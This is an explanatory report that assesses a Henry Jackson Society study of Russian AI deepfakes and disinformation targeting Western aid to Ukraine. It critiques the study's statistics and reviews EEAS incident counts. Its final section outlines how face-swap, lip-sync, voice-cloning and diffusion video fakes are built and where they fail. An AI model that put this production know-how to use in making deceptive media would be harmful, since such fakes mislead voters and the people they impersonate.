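# The Henry Jackson Society report on Russian deepfakes and Western support for Ukraine

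## What do "grey-zone warfare" and "deepfake" mean, and why does Western support matter to Ukraine?

In *Russian Disinformation About Ukraine*, Michael McManus argues that the Russian government uses deepfake videos and other AI tools to spread lies about Ukraine in order to reduce Western support for the country and isolate it. McManus is research director of the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank that publicised the report with an online event on 14 April 2026 (Smart Thinking, *Russian disinformation about Ukraine*, 2026).

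Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war was still going on in early December 2026, when European, Ukrainian and American officials met to agree a position before peace talks with Russia, as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Ukraine fights with weapons and money from abroad, so what foreign voters believe about Ukraine may affect its ability to fight.

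### Disinformation, deepfakes and cheaper fakes

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. After Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in March 2022, the Russian government claimed that Ukraine had staged the massacre to gain Western support. *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites this claim as one of many Russian attempts to hide well-documented atrocities. Someone who believed the claim and reposted it would be spreading misinformation, which is false content shared without the intent to deceive.

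A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, or so that an invented person or scene seems real. The Ukrainian Week gives the example of a deepfake of Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, with false claims about her position on Russia. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual content that used AI to swap faces, and academic usage has stayed close to that origin. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 papers. About 95% of the papers defined deepfakes in terms of transferring one person's identity on to another, and only 6% covered people who never existed.

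The wider sense of "deepfake" suits the war better. *Russia weaponising AI deepfakes in grey zone warfare to shatter Western support*, Ward's article for the British radio station LBC about McManus's report, describes deepfake videos of frightened "Ukrainian soldiers" whose faces came from stolen pictures of Russian social media users. The soldiers do not exist, and the videos would deceive viewers just as well if software had invented the faces too.

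An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. The term refers to the people, accounts and websites that produce and spread fakes, rather than to any single fake. Around the Winter Olympics in Milan in February 2026, an operation that researchers call Matryoshka made it seem that Kirsty Coventry, the president of the International Olympic Committee, had accused Ukrainian athletes of coming "for insane political PR". She had said nothing of the sort, according to The Ukrainian Week. By the end of that month, the BBC's verification team had documented at least 35 videos that impersonated media brands and government organisations in connection with the Games, one of which had drawn more than a million views.

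The European Union calls deceptive influence operations from abroad "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. The term covers more than disinformation, so anonymous accounts that are run from another country and pose as local voters before an election would count even if most of their posts were accurate. A joint report by Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation and the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes Russian FIMI as an attack on trust in democratic institutions as well as a way of spreading falsehoods. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*, the EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, and did not establish who was responsible for the other 65%.

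Many fakes need no AI. Someone can put a false caption on real footage, so that an explosion in one country is presented as one in another. They can cut a qualification from a speech, pay an actor to play a whistleblower, or paste a broadcaster's logo on to an invented news item. McManus covers such methods as well as deepfakes, and Ward mentions genuine images out of context and fake reports that mimic Western news organisations. Software that looks for traces of AI generation will not flag a genuine clip with a false caption. A count of Russian fakes is also not a count of deepfakes, although headlines often confuse the two. Some items combine AI with other methods, such as a cloned voice laid over real footage beneath a copied logo.

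### The grey zone, and the quarrel over the term

Grey-zone warfare is hostile action by a state, such as sabotage, cyberattack or disinformation, that stays below the level likely to provoke a military response. For NATO countries, the most important threshold is Article 5 of the alliance's treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. In *The Russian threat to European security*, LSE IDEAS, the foreign-policy think tank of the London School of Economics, warned early in 2026 of Russian challenges to NATO's eastern members that would fall short of Article 5 but still undermine confidence within the alliance.

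A state weaker than the alliance it faces has good reason to stay under that line. The Institute for the Study of War argues that Russia is weak relative to its goals, though not weak in itself, and that influencing other people's decisions is a cheap way to close the gap. Social media costs little, and a failed information campaign is less expensive and less visible than a military defeat. The government behind a campaign can also pause or restart it at will, and sometimes deny it. Acts of uncertain origin are especially useful against an alliance, because its members have to argue over what happened before they can discuss how to respond.

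Oscar Jonsson, a researcher at the Swedish Defence University, thinks the concept of grey-zone warfare does harm. He wrote the chapter on it in Jonsson, Lanoszka and colleagues' *Myths and misconceptions around Russian military intent* (2022), published by the London institute Chatham House. Jonsson disputes the assumption that Russia succeeds because its actions are hard to make out. The soldiers who entered Crimea in 2014 wore unmarked uniforms, but Western leaders could have identified them. Jonsson argues that the leaders declined to because they would then have had to act. Barack Obama knew enough about Russian interference in the 2016 US election to tell Vladimir Putin in person to "cut it out", but he made no credible threat. By early December 2021 the press was reporting US intelligence about a Russian force of 175,000 troops for a possible invasion, but European leaders still preferred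 to believe that Russia would not invade.

Jonsson also argues that the idea of a space between war and peace has no legal meaning. The operative articles of the UN Charter prohibit the threat or use of force, whatever the weapon, and do not mention "war". The United States last formally declared war during the Second World War, so if a declaration were the test, every American conflict since would be in the grey zone. The practical worry is that governments that see ambiguity as the problem will work on attribution and new laws. Neither will help much if they lack political will, and talk of a grey zone then gives them an excuse to do nothing.

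Russian military thinkers do not seem to separate grey-zone activity from open war as the Western term does. From 2013 the Russian General Staff explored what it called "new generation warfare", which LSE IDEAS describes as covering a single spectrum of coercion, from low-level hybrid actions through conventional offensives to the first use of nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War cites Russian military writers who hold that all activities, including physical attacks, should aim to affect information. On that view, disinformation is an ordinary part of war rather than a substitute for it.

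In *Deterring Kremlin Grey Zone Aggression Against NATO*, a 2025 guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Joe Morley-Davies argues for keeping the term. Morley-Davies draws the opposite lesson from Crimea, arguing that masked troops and a flood of disinformation worked because they exploited the West's legal and political thresholds for a response. By the time anyone had settled what was happening, Russia held the peninsula. In Syria, Russia helped obscure responsibility for the Assad government's chemical attacks, which Morley-Davies thinks probably contributed to Obama's failure to enforce a publicly declared red line. It is useful to have a term for deliberate attempts to work around such thresholds.

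Both accounts blame Western governments for hesitating and call for deterrence, but they disagree about whether the doubt is genuine. Jonsson's examples are columns of troops and a hacking campaign that American intelligence was already watching. A fake video posted by an anonymous account is harder to attribute, and the EEAS left a large share of incidents unattributed, which suggests that doubt about authorship is often real. The legal argument is also weaker for a fake video, which is not obviously a use of force under the Charter. The term "grey-zone warfare" seems adequate for disinformation, at least, as long as nobody takes it to mean that a response is impossible.

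### Reflexive control

Current practice comes partly from the Soviet idea of "reflexive control", which the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre defined in 1967 as a process in which one side in a conflict gives the other the grounds for its decision. The aim is to get an opponent to accept your premises and then reason freely, and perhaps logically, to the decision you wanted. The Institute for the Study of War gives the example of Putin's claim in 2021 that talk of Ukraine joining NATO posed an imminent danger to Russia. Anyone who accepted that claim was some way towards accepting that the invasion was justified.

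Applied to aid, the premise is that a Russian victory is inevitable, and the conclusion is that sending more weapons is futile. A faked video of a weeping soldier, an invented story about a Ukrainian official's villa or a true report of a lost town can each make the premise a little easier to believe, so no single fake has to persuade people on its own. This also makes success difficult to measure, because a voter may stop believing each lie but keep the general impression. The institute itself says that Russian information operations regularly fail or succeed only in part, and sometimes backfire. Russia's denials over Bucha did not prevent broad condemnation, and Western military aid seems to have risen afterwards.

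### Who arms and pays for Ukraine

Ukraine's allies send weapons and money, and impose sanctions that make the war more expensive for Russia. In October 2026, EU foreign ministers approved their 22nd sanctions package, which added about 1,600 people and organisations to the list. This was the largest single expansion since the full-scale invasion began, and more than half of the additions had ties to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

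The source of the weapons and money has changed greatly. From 2022 to 2024 the United States provided an average of €17.3 billion a year in military aid and €13.3 billion in financial and humanitarian aid, as Zaikova reports in *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*, using data from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. In 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the institute recorded one American military package worth €0.4 billion and no new financial or humanitarian commitments.

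European donors made up most of the difference. In 2025 their military aid was 67% above the average of the three previous years and their other aid 59% above, though total military aid from all donors was still 13% below, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). The EU then agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. Early money from this loan helped lift military aid in June 2026 to €7.2 billion, the highest monthly figure since April 2024, as BSS's *Ukraine military aid surged in June despite long-term shortages* (2026) reports. June was exceptional, as donors have averaged €2.94 billion a month in military aid since American funding stopped in February 2025, down from €3.46 billion before. Financial and humanitarian aid in the first half of 2026 was 41% below the 2025 monthly average, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support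 Tracker* (2026).

EU institutions supplied almost 90% of Europe's financial and humanitarian aid to Ukraine in 2025, which spreads the cost across member states roughly in line with the size of their economies. Weapons still depend on individual governments. Euromaidan Press' *Germany triples, Britain doubles* lists Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands as the core group. Northern and Western Europe together provided about 95% of European military aid in 2025, according to *Europe steps up* (Trebesch and Nishikawa, 2026).

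The United States remains important as a supplier. The Kiel Institute calculates that European donors bought at least €3 billion of military aid for Ukraine from American companies between January and June 2026. They also pay for weapons from American stocks through a NATO scheme called PURL, and they have few alternatives for Patriot air-defence systems. Direct American aid has shrunk to $400 million, which Congress approved in December 2025. *Trump administration obligates $307M for military aid to Ukraine* (Zengerle and Stone, 2026) reports that the administration had committed $307 million of it by late September 2026, with deliveries to run as late as October 2029. In November, 32 members of Congress from both parties were still demanding an explanation for delays, according to Militarnyi's *Congress Demands Pentagon Chief Explain Delay in $400 Million Ukraine Aid* (2026).

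### Why voters' opinion could matter to Moscow

Nearly all of this help passes through governments that voters can remove. After one change of government in the United States, roughly €30 billion a year in aid all but disappeared. This shows how much Russia can gain from a political shift in another country, though not whether Russian disinformation influenced the election. A comparable gain on the battlefield would come slowly. At the rate of advance when the Institute for the Study of War wrote its primer, Russian forces would have needed more than a century to capture the rest of Ukraine.

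Six countries now provide so much of the military aid that a change of mind in one of them, especially Germany, would matter more than it did when Washington was paying. New EU sanctions require the agreement of every member government, so a single hostile one can hold them up. LSE IDEAS names the Trump administration and public opinion in a number of European countries as NATO's weakest links. The Henry Jackson Society's *Russian Disinformation About Ukraine*, the text for its launch event, says Russia hopes to "grind down" support. Public opinion would not have to turn against Ukraine outright for that to happen, because voters who merely lose interest make it easier for a government to spend the money elsewhere.

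Germans are already having that argument openly. Alice Weidel, co-leader of the far-right Alternative for Germany, has urged the government to end its support, while the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, defends it, according to EconoTimes' *Kiel Puts Ukraine-Directed Aid at €41.7 Billion of Germany's €100.9 Billion* (2026). Even the official figures are easy to misread. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* showed in October 2026 that only about €41.7 billion of the €100 billion Berlin reports as bilateral aid to Ukraine qualifies as such. Another €35.9 billion was spending inside Germany, largely on refugees, and €22 billion was military aid promised for the future. A campaigner who wants voters to resent the cost can therefore quote the government's own total instead of using a deepfake.

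Changes in public opinion could take time to affect the front, because the EU has already agreed its loan for 2026 and 2027, and a bad month in the polls does not cancel it. The Irish Times' *European allies say more support crucial for Ukraine to withstand ‘long’ winter* (2026) reports that European leaders pledged further aid in Berlin on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen. Public opinion is more likely to matter at elections and when governments decide what follows the loan.

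## What does the report claim, and how strong is its evidence?

McManus moderated the online event at which the Henry Jackson Society presented the report. McManus has worked in politics and international relations for nearly 20 years, including time in Brussels advising Members of the European Parliament on trade and aid deals, some of which were assistance packages for Ukraine. The speakers were Darren Lilleker, a professor of political communication at Bournemouth University, and Marina Miron, a visiting researcher at King's College London. One listing of the event also includes Nina Jankowicz, who wrote *How to Lose the Information War*. By 26 April 2026, Ward had written about the report for LBC, calling it a "landmark study".

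The Society's public summary of the report is a single paragraph with no figures. The figures and nearly all the examples here come from Ward's news article. Where a claim below rests on Ward alone, McManus may have given more evidence for it than Ward had room to include.

### The publisher

Academics and students at Cambridge founded the Henry Jackson Society in March 2005. They named it after a Democratic US senator who supported New Deal policies at home and a hard line against the Soviet Union abroad. The Society is a London-based charity with ten staff and 18 volunteers. Its income in 2025 was about £1.13 million, slightly less than it spent. In 2011 it merged with another think tank, the Centre for Social Cohesion, whose donors became a significant source of the Society's income.

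The Society calls itself non-partisan and says it works to spread democracy and liberal values. Journalists and critics describe it as right-wing, neoconservative or neoliberal. Alan Mendoza, its executive director, left the Conservative Party for Reform UK in November 2025 and became Reform's chief adviser on global affairs. Some critics, including Matthew Jamison, one of the Society's founders, accuse it of hostility towards Muslims. Jamison publicly disowned it in 2017.

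The Henry Jackson Society has argued since its foundation for strong Western armed forces and an assertive foreign policy, and a finding that Russian disinformation is growing supports what it already recommends. This is a reason to check the report's figures, but not to dismiss them, and the Society's politics have little bearing on whether Russia makes fake videos. The Russian government declared the Society an "undesirable organisation" in 2026.

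### The argument in five steps

Put together, the summary and Ward's article give this argument:

1. Sanctions and military reversals push Russia towards disinformation, which it uses as a tool of coercion.
2. AI makes the fakes more convincing, so people find it harder to tell them from the truth.
3. Social media spreads the fakes quickly, with the help of coordinated accounts.
4. People lose trust in governments, the media and public institutions.
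5. Support for Ukraine weakens, which leaves the country isolated and more vulnerable.

McManus states the first step in the summary and describes the fifth as Russia's goal. Ward supplies most of the steps in between, and reports a warning that the loss of trust "could ultimately weaken" support. Neither claims that McManus measured the fifth step.

The effect of Russian deepfakes on Western support for Ukraine would be hard for anyone to measure. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* looks at several Russian operations against Britain, including the use of Doppelgänger, an operation known for copying Western news sites, to smear public figures. One of its two main purposes is to lay out the "building blocks" of a method for estimating such effects, which suggests that researchers have not yet agreed on one.

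The steps are also fairly independent. Russia might produce just as much disinformation when it is winning. The first step would then be wrong, but the other four could still be right. The first step matters mostly for prediction, because if Russian campaigns follow setbacks and sanctions, governments can prepare for them.

Much of what Ward describes does not need AI, although LBC's headline is about AI deepfakes. Ward mentions out-of-context pictures, imitation news reports, Russian officials who call Ukraine a "Nazi state", invented stories about refugees committing crimes or cheating the welfare system in Poland and Germany, and networks of accounts that argue both sides of a question to inflame it. Only the fabricated clips of President Zelensky and the videos of non-existent soldiers clearly involve AI. *War of Words* (Nurcombe, 2026), a report for another British think tank, the Coalition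 for Global Prosperity, emphasises how closely Russia's current campaigns resemble Soviet ones. If most of the material is of an old kind, AI has to make a large difference to the rest for the second step to be convincing.

### Did disinformation double in early 2023?

Ward writes that Russian disinformation aimed at NATO countries doubled in early 2023, as the Kremlin tried to make up for setbacks on the battlefield. Ward does not say which dataset the figure comes from, which months it covers or what McManus counted.

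"Doubled" could mean compared with the last months of 2022 or with early 2022, when the invasion began, and it could refer to articles, posts, false claims or whole campaigns. If 300 accounts repost one forged document, an analyst can record one incident or 300 posts, and a change in reposting habits could double the post count without affecting the incident count. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), by the EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation, shows how large the difference can be. The Ukrainian centre's detection tool found 244,000 publications about Ukraine's bid to join the EU between January 2025 and May 2026, with 1.39 billion views. These figures came from monitoring the whole subject, and the centre saw signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as synchronised posting, in 2,660 of the sources. The EEAS instead counts incidents, and records several hundred a year across all subjects.

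Datasets also differ in the sources and audiences they cover. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *A Year of Disinformation* covers the war up to 23 January 2023 and draws on a dashboard that tracks more than 700 Twitter accounts and 25 media outlets with ties to the Russian and Chinese states. It covers only overt messaging, so it would not include a fake video from an anonymous account. The EU's EUvsDisinfo database collects disinformation articles, but those from the first 17 months of the war overwhelmingly addressed Russian speakers and other audiences outside the EU and NATO.

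Which disinformation counts as "aimed at NATO countries" is also unclear. *NATO Has Russia in its Sights* (2023), a monitoring report from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, describes a burst of Russian disinformation in the last week of January 2023, which would fit the period Ward gives. The disinformation mainly targeted Ukraine's mobilisation of soldiers. Russian media also claimed that week that Turkey would soon leave NATO and that the West had secret plans to destroy Russia. Those stories are about NATO, but they may well have been meant for a Russian audience.

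The closest public figure to McManus's comes from the EEAS (2024), which investigated 750 incidents of foreign information manipulation between December 2022 and November 2023, almost double the number for the year before. McManus may have used a different source, and the EEAS figure covers a full year and includes incidents with no connection to Ukraine, but the timing roughly matches. The EEAS attributed the increase largely to its new method, which let analysts search in a more targeted way, and described it as a near-doubling of "cases and capacity for detection and analysis". It also warned against drawing conclusions about general trends from the data.

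Even a well-founded figure from early 2023 would provide almost no evidence about AI. Fewer than 20 of the 750 incidents (under 3%) used AI-generated media. The EEAS found that people making the fakes mostly reused existing photographs, screenshots and memes, or edited video clips and articles, all of which was already cheap. It called AI "an evolution rather than a revolution". If Russia doubled its disinformation in those months, it did so with older methods, and the figure cannot show the effect of the much better AI tools of 2026.

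### Does disinformation follow pressure on Russia?

Ward reports more generally that activity increases when Russia is under heightened pressure, including after Ukrainian gains and after new sanctions or support packages. This is plausible, because a government has reason to lie about battlefield setbacks and disinformation costs little to produce. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, describes Russian sources that use AI-generated videos to claim control of Ukrainian territory that Russia has not seized. These videos seem to be a substitute for real gains, but this does not show that they become more common when the army does badly.

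The timing in early 2023 fits only loosely. Ukraine had made its largest gains earlier, in the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and at Kherson in November, and in January 2023 Russian forces were capturing the town of Soledar. A campaign might take two or three months to organise. But if a rise can count as a response whether it comes a week or three months after a setback, almost any rise will count.

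Sanctions have the same problem. The EU adopted 22 packages between February 2022 and October 2026, about one every two and a half months. If an analyst counts a rise as matching a package when it comes in the same month or the month after, and the packages were evenly spaced, about three-quarters of all months would qualify, even without counting American sanctions, arms deliveries, summits or Ukrainian advances.

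Another possible explanation is that disinformation follows the news. New missiles for Ukraine put pressure on Russia, but they also make headlines, and a fake spreads further when people are already searching for its subject. The EEAS began recording links to events in 2023 and connected 160 of that year's 750 incidents with 94 events. The events that set off the most incidents included the Hamas attack on Israel in October, the coup in Niger in July and a speech in February by Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief. None of these was a Ukrainian victory or a package of sanctions. Borrell spoke at the conference where the EEAS launched its first report on these threats, so the EEAS was especially likely to notice disinformation about his speech.

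The EEAS (2026) found that specific events, especially breaking news and elections, triggered nearly half of all incidents in 2025. Election dates don't depend on how Russia is doing at the front. The EEAS also expects Russian activity to grow in 2026, partly because the budget for Russia's state-controlled media is due to rise by 7% to 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion). That suggests steady investment more than a reaction to particular setbacks.

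McManus's account of Russia's motive doesn't quite fit this timing. A fake meant to reduce Western aid would work best before a parliament votes on the money, and by the time ministers announce a package it is rather late. A rise after the announcement looks more like retaliation, or an effort to turn the public against what has been agreed, than an attempt to influence the decision. *Beyond the Battlefield* offers a reason for Russia's choice of target that has little to do with setbacks. The EEAS and the Center for Countering Disinformation report that a growing share of Russian effort against Ukraine's EU membership is aimed at audiences in the EU and abroad. They think this is probably because Ukrainians remain strongly in favour of joining, so opinion in the EU matters more to the outcome.

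### The companion study of cyberattacks

McManus has tested a similar idea on cyberattacks, and the Society has published more about that study's method. In *Catching Sandworm*, named after a Russian hacking unit, McManus hypothesised that Russia escalates cyberattacks in response to NATO countries' political or military support for Ukraine, and that it also does so after hostile diplomacy, such as public criticism or statements about sanctions. McManus built a timeline of attacks from CyberPeace Institute data, which records them by country, type and sector, and compared it with political and military events.

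Ward's *Russia's hackers have the UK in their sights* reports that recorded attacks on the United Kingdom rose from seven in 2022 to 27 in January 2023 alone. It also reports that attacks increased nine-fold in the month after Britain announced that it would supply Storm Shadow missiles, and almost fivefold after a government spokesman described Russia as a rival. *A new Cold War is already under way*, McManus's opinion article for LBC, treats both events as causes, saying that the missile announcement "triggered" the nine-fold increase and the spokesman's statement "provoked" the almost fivefold one. The event page for the Henry Jackson Society's *Catching Sandworm* gives an increase of more than 1,500% in a single year and describes it as "directly linked" with British support for Ukraine.

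The jump in January 2023 was too large to be luck. At a rate of seven attacks a year, random variation would practically never produce 27 in one month. But the cause may not have been anything Britain did. CERT-EU's *Cyber Security Brief 23-02* (2023), from the body that protects the EU institutions' computer systems, covers the same month and mentions denial-of-service or other attacks on nine other European countries, from Portugal to Estonia. The attacks on Britain may have been part of a wider European wave that British actions did not trigger. The institute may also have begun to record small attacks that it had previously left out, which is in effect what happened to the EEAS's figures on disinformation.

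A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. One group can hit a dozen sites in an afternoon, and a dataset may record that as a dozen attacks. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing 2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (2024) gives this sort of disruption an average intensity score of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Breaking into a system without misusing it scores only 1.1. The number of attacks can therefore rise without a similar rise in harm. Totals also differ in which attacks they include. CERT-EU analysed 806 cyberattacks associated with the war between January 2022 and early February 2023, including attacks on Russia and Belarus.

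The multiples in McManus's article are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, because a nine-fold rise could be from one attack to nine or from five to 45. The second hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because British officials criticise Russia in public so often that any month with a peak in attacks will come after a hostile speech.

McManus's explanation has some outside support. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes an alert that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued on 19 January 2026 about pro-Russian "hacktivists", or politically motivated hackers, who were persistently targeting British organisations. CYJAX's *Russian hacktivist attacks against the UK* (2026) covers a campaign that month against British government, finance and transport bodies, and attributes it to British support for Ukraine. ZeroFox and CYJAX both sell security services, but they are probably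 right that such groups want to punish Ukraine's supporters. That motive doesn't establish whether the attacks come in the weeks after particular announcements. Even if they do, the people who knock websites offline are not necessarily those who make fake videos, and the two may not follow the same timetable.

### How often a count doubles by chance

A single doubling proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst records an average of ten incidents a month, the underlying rate never changes, and incidents happen independently. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is e^(−10) × 10^k ÷ k!, where k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1.

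The probability of 20 or more in a given month is about 0.35%, so an analyst who had named that month in advance would have good reason to think that something had happened. A high month found by searching four years of data is weaker evidence, because the probability that at least one month in 48 reaches 20 is 1 − 0.9965^48, or about 15%. If six countries are counted separately and each behaves in the same way, the probability that at least one of them has such a month is about 63%.

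The baseline matters even more. If "doubled" means "at least twice the month before", a slightly low month followed by a slightly high one is enough, such as six and then 12. With the same average of ten, this happens by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year.

Real incidents are not independent, which makes months with many incidents even more common. Suppose they come in campaigns of five, with an average of two campaigns a month. The average is still ten incidents a month, but four campaigns are enough to reach 20, and the probability of at least four in a given month is about 14%. Over four years, at least one such month is almost certain.

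Ward's phrase "early 2023" suggests that the rise lasted longer than a month, which would make it harder to explain by chance. But better monitoring would also produce a lasting rise.

### What a sound test would need

To test the link with pressure, a researcher would make two decisions before looking at the counts. The first is which events to include, such as every sanctions package and every Ukrainian advance above a certain size. The second is how soon after an event a response must come, perhaps within 14 days. Otherwise, someone could find a peak first and then search the newspapers for its cause.

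Disinformation counts after the listed events need to be higher than in ordinary fortnights, and higher than after events that made as much news without hurting Russia, such as an election or the coup in Niger. If disinformation rises equally after both kinds of event, Russia is responding to attention rather than pressure. The researcher can then place the same number of events on random dates, several thousand times, and count how often the random dates fit the peaks as well as the real ones do. If they do so one time in five, the pattern is weak.

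Better monitoring is the hardest factor to correct for. One method is to follow a fixed list of channels in a fixed set of languages, but operators abandon old accounts and open new ones, so the list misses more activity over time. Another is to use Chinese operations as a control. China has little reason to react to a Ukrainian advance, so if Chinese and Russian incidents both double in the same month, the analysts have probably improved their search. The EEAS records both, but it attributed only about 32 incidents to China in 2025, which is very few for a monthly comparison.

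*Catching Sandworm* provides some of what readers need to judge its evidence, since McManus states the hypotheses and names the dataset. The Society's summary does not mention comparison periods or changes in recording.

### The EU's count for 2025

The most detailed public figures on the subject come from the EEAS, which counted 540 incidents for 2025, involving about 43,000 pieces of content and 10,500 websites and social media channels. The EEAS defines an incident as an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. Analysts find incidents by monitoring known networks and searching open sources, then describe each one in a standard data format so that others can compare them.

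These figures broadly support the idea that Russia targets Ukraine and its backers. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94, Germany in 71 and the United Kingdom in 36. The EEAS left about two-thirds of all incidents unattributed, but these also showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The EEAS judged that Russia shifted during the year from targeting both Europe and the United States to concentrating more on Europe. That would make sense, since Europe was taking over the cost of the war.

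The count is much less useful as a measure of how much disinformation there is. The EEAS describes it as a selective sample that is not meant to represent overall activity, and the EEAS does not monitor all regions or languages. Some 88% of the recorded content was on X, partly because fake accounts are easy to create there and partly because most other large platforms restrict researchers' access to data. The total fell by 28%, from 750 incidents in the year to November 2023 to 540 in 2025. If the EEAS is right that attacks became more frequent and intense in 2025, the total does not measure their volume.

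AI played a part in 147 of the 540 incidents, or 27%, up from 41 the year before. Part of that increase may come from analysts paying more attention to AI, and they can count only what they recognise. But the rise from a handful of cases in 2023 is large, and it supports McManus's view that AI has become a normal tool of Russian disinformation much better than the doubling does. The 27% covers any use of AI to create or distribute content, not only deepfakes. It includes machine-written articles, translation, cartoons and comments from fake accounts, and it counts Chinese operations as well as Russian ones.

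The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026) misreports the figure. It gives 540 as the number of incidents involving AI, up from 180 the year before, but 540 is the total for incidents of every kind.

The EEAS also judges that much of the AI content of 2025 was poor, because the operators preferred quantity to quality. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that plants invented scandals through staged or AI-made videos, released some that an average viewer could easily recognise as fake, and few people engaged with them. However, the EEAS describes videos that impersonate particular people as increasingly sophisticated and credible, and says that voice cloning has become a standard technique.

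## How are the fake videos and voices made, and can they be detected?

Someone making a deepfake can clone a voice, swap one person's face for another's, change a real speaker's lip movements to match new words, or generate a whole scene from a written description. Each technique needs different source material and produces different flaws, so software that detects one may miss another.

### Face swapping

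The original deepfake software used neural networks, programs that learn from examples. An encoder network compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and a decoder network turns such a list back into a picture. The method uses one encoder for both people in a face swap but a separate decoder for each (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, 2026).

To put a politician's face on an actor, the software first trains an encoder on pictures of both people, while one decoder learns to rebuild the actor's face and another the politician's. Both decoders work from the encoder's numbers, so these come to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expression, head angle and lighting. Each decoder supplies the features of its own face. To make the fake, the software encodes a frame of the actor and passes the numbers to the politician's decoder,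 which draws the politician's face with the actor's expression. The software then blends this face into the frame, usually with blurring and smoothing to hide the join, according to *Deepfake Detection* (2022).

This early method needs many pictures of both people in varied poses and light, and the maker has to train it again for every new pair. Training took several days on high-end graphics processors, according to *OGAN* (2020). Many newer systems avoid this retraining. They use a face-recognition network to extract a person's identity from a picture, then feed it to a general model that works on faces that were not in its training data.

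Face swapping keeps the actor's real movements and a real background. It works less well when the head turns far to one side or something covers the face. Liu and colleagues add that it often leaves inconsistent lighting or small errors around the edge of the face, which trained observers can easily spot.

### Lip-syncing

Lip-syncing changes only the mouth in a video. The software covers the lower part of the face in each frame, and a neural network fills in the gap. According to *FacEDiT* (2025), one such system, Diff2Lip, uses three inputs: the covered frame, which shows how the head is positioned; another frame, which shows what the person's mouth looks like; and a short stretch of the new audio, which determines the shape of the lips. An influential earlier system, Wav2Lip, used a second network to check whether the lips matched the sound, and the first network was trained to pass that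 check.

The maker needs only some footage of the target and a new soundtrack. The podium, flag and gestures are genuine, so the technique is well suited to faking official statements. The mouth is the weak point. Newer systems produce a good overall picture but often can't control the details of the mouth precisely, according to *EfficientSync* (2026), and Liu and colleagues note that keeping the lips accurate across languages is hard. Changing light and objects passing in front of the face have also caused errors, although *ComplexSync* (2026) presents a system designed to handle both in real time.

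### Voice cloning

A voice-cloning system separates what a person says from how they sound. It uses a sample recording to derive numbers that describe the speaker's timbre, rhythm, accent and style. It combines these numbers with new words, which the maker can type or have someone else speak, and predicts the acoustic features of the resulting speech. A final component called a vocoder turns those features into a sound wave, as Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*.

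VALL-E, a system that Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. Such a short sample reveals little about how someone sounds when angry or pronounces a particular name, but the maker of a fake can usually find hours of recordings of a politician. Cloned speech may still have an unnaturally smooth sound spectrum or a voice that changes slightly from one sentence to the next, but software doesn't reliably detect it. Zhang and colleagues cite error rates of up to 23% for voice-verification systems on high-quality synthetic speech.

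### Generating a whole scene

Most current video generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to real videos in many small steps until only noise remains. Each step is x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε, where x_(t−1) is the video before the step, ε is new random noise, and β_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise is added. A neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step.

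To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it estimates the noise and removes a little of it, guided by a written description. It usually works on a compressed version of the video, which takes much less computing. It also has to keep faces, lighting and movement consistent from frame to frame.

To make a video with a diffusion model, the maker needs only a sentence or two of description. Many models also accept a photograph as the first frame, which helps when the video must show a particular person or place. Diffusion is the obvious choice for an event that never happened or a soldier who doesn't exist. Its typical errors are objects or faces that change shape over time and movements that don't follow from one another. These errors are more likely in longer clips, and the maker can hide some of them by cutting between short ones.

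### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, text-to-video models were research demonstrations that produced a few seconds of obviously artificial footage, so making a convincing fake of a politician required editing a real video. As late as October 2025, Liu and colleagues judged that diffusion models for still images were better at stylised pictures than at photorealistic human faces, though they saw the gap closing.

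The gap between fake and real video seems to have closed for short clips. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public. When one free model generated clips from a photograph, viewers judged them fake about as rarely as they did real footage. Some generators now also produce matching sound.

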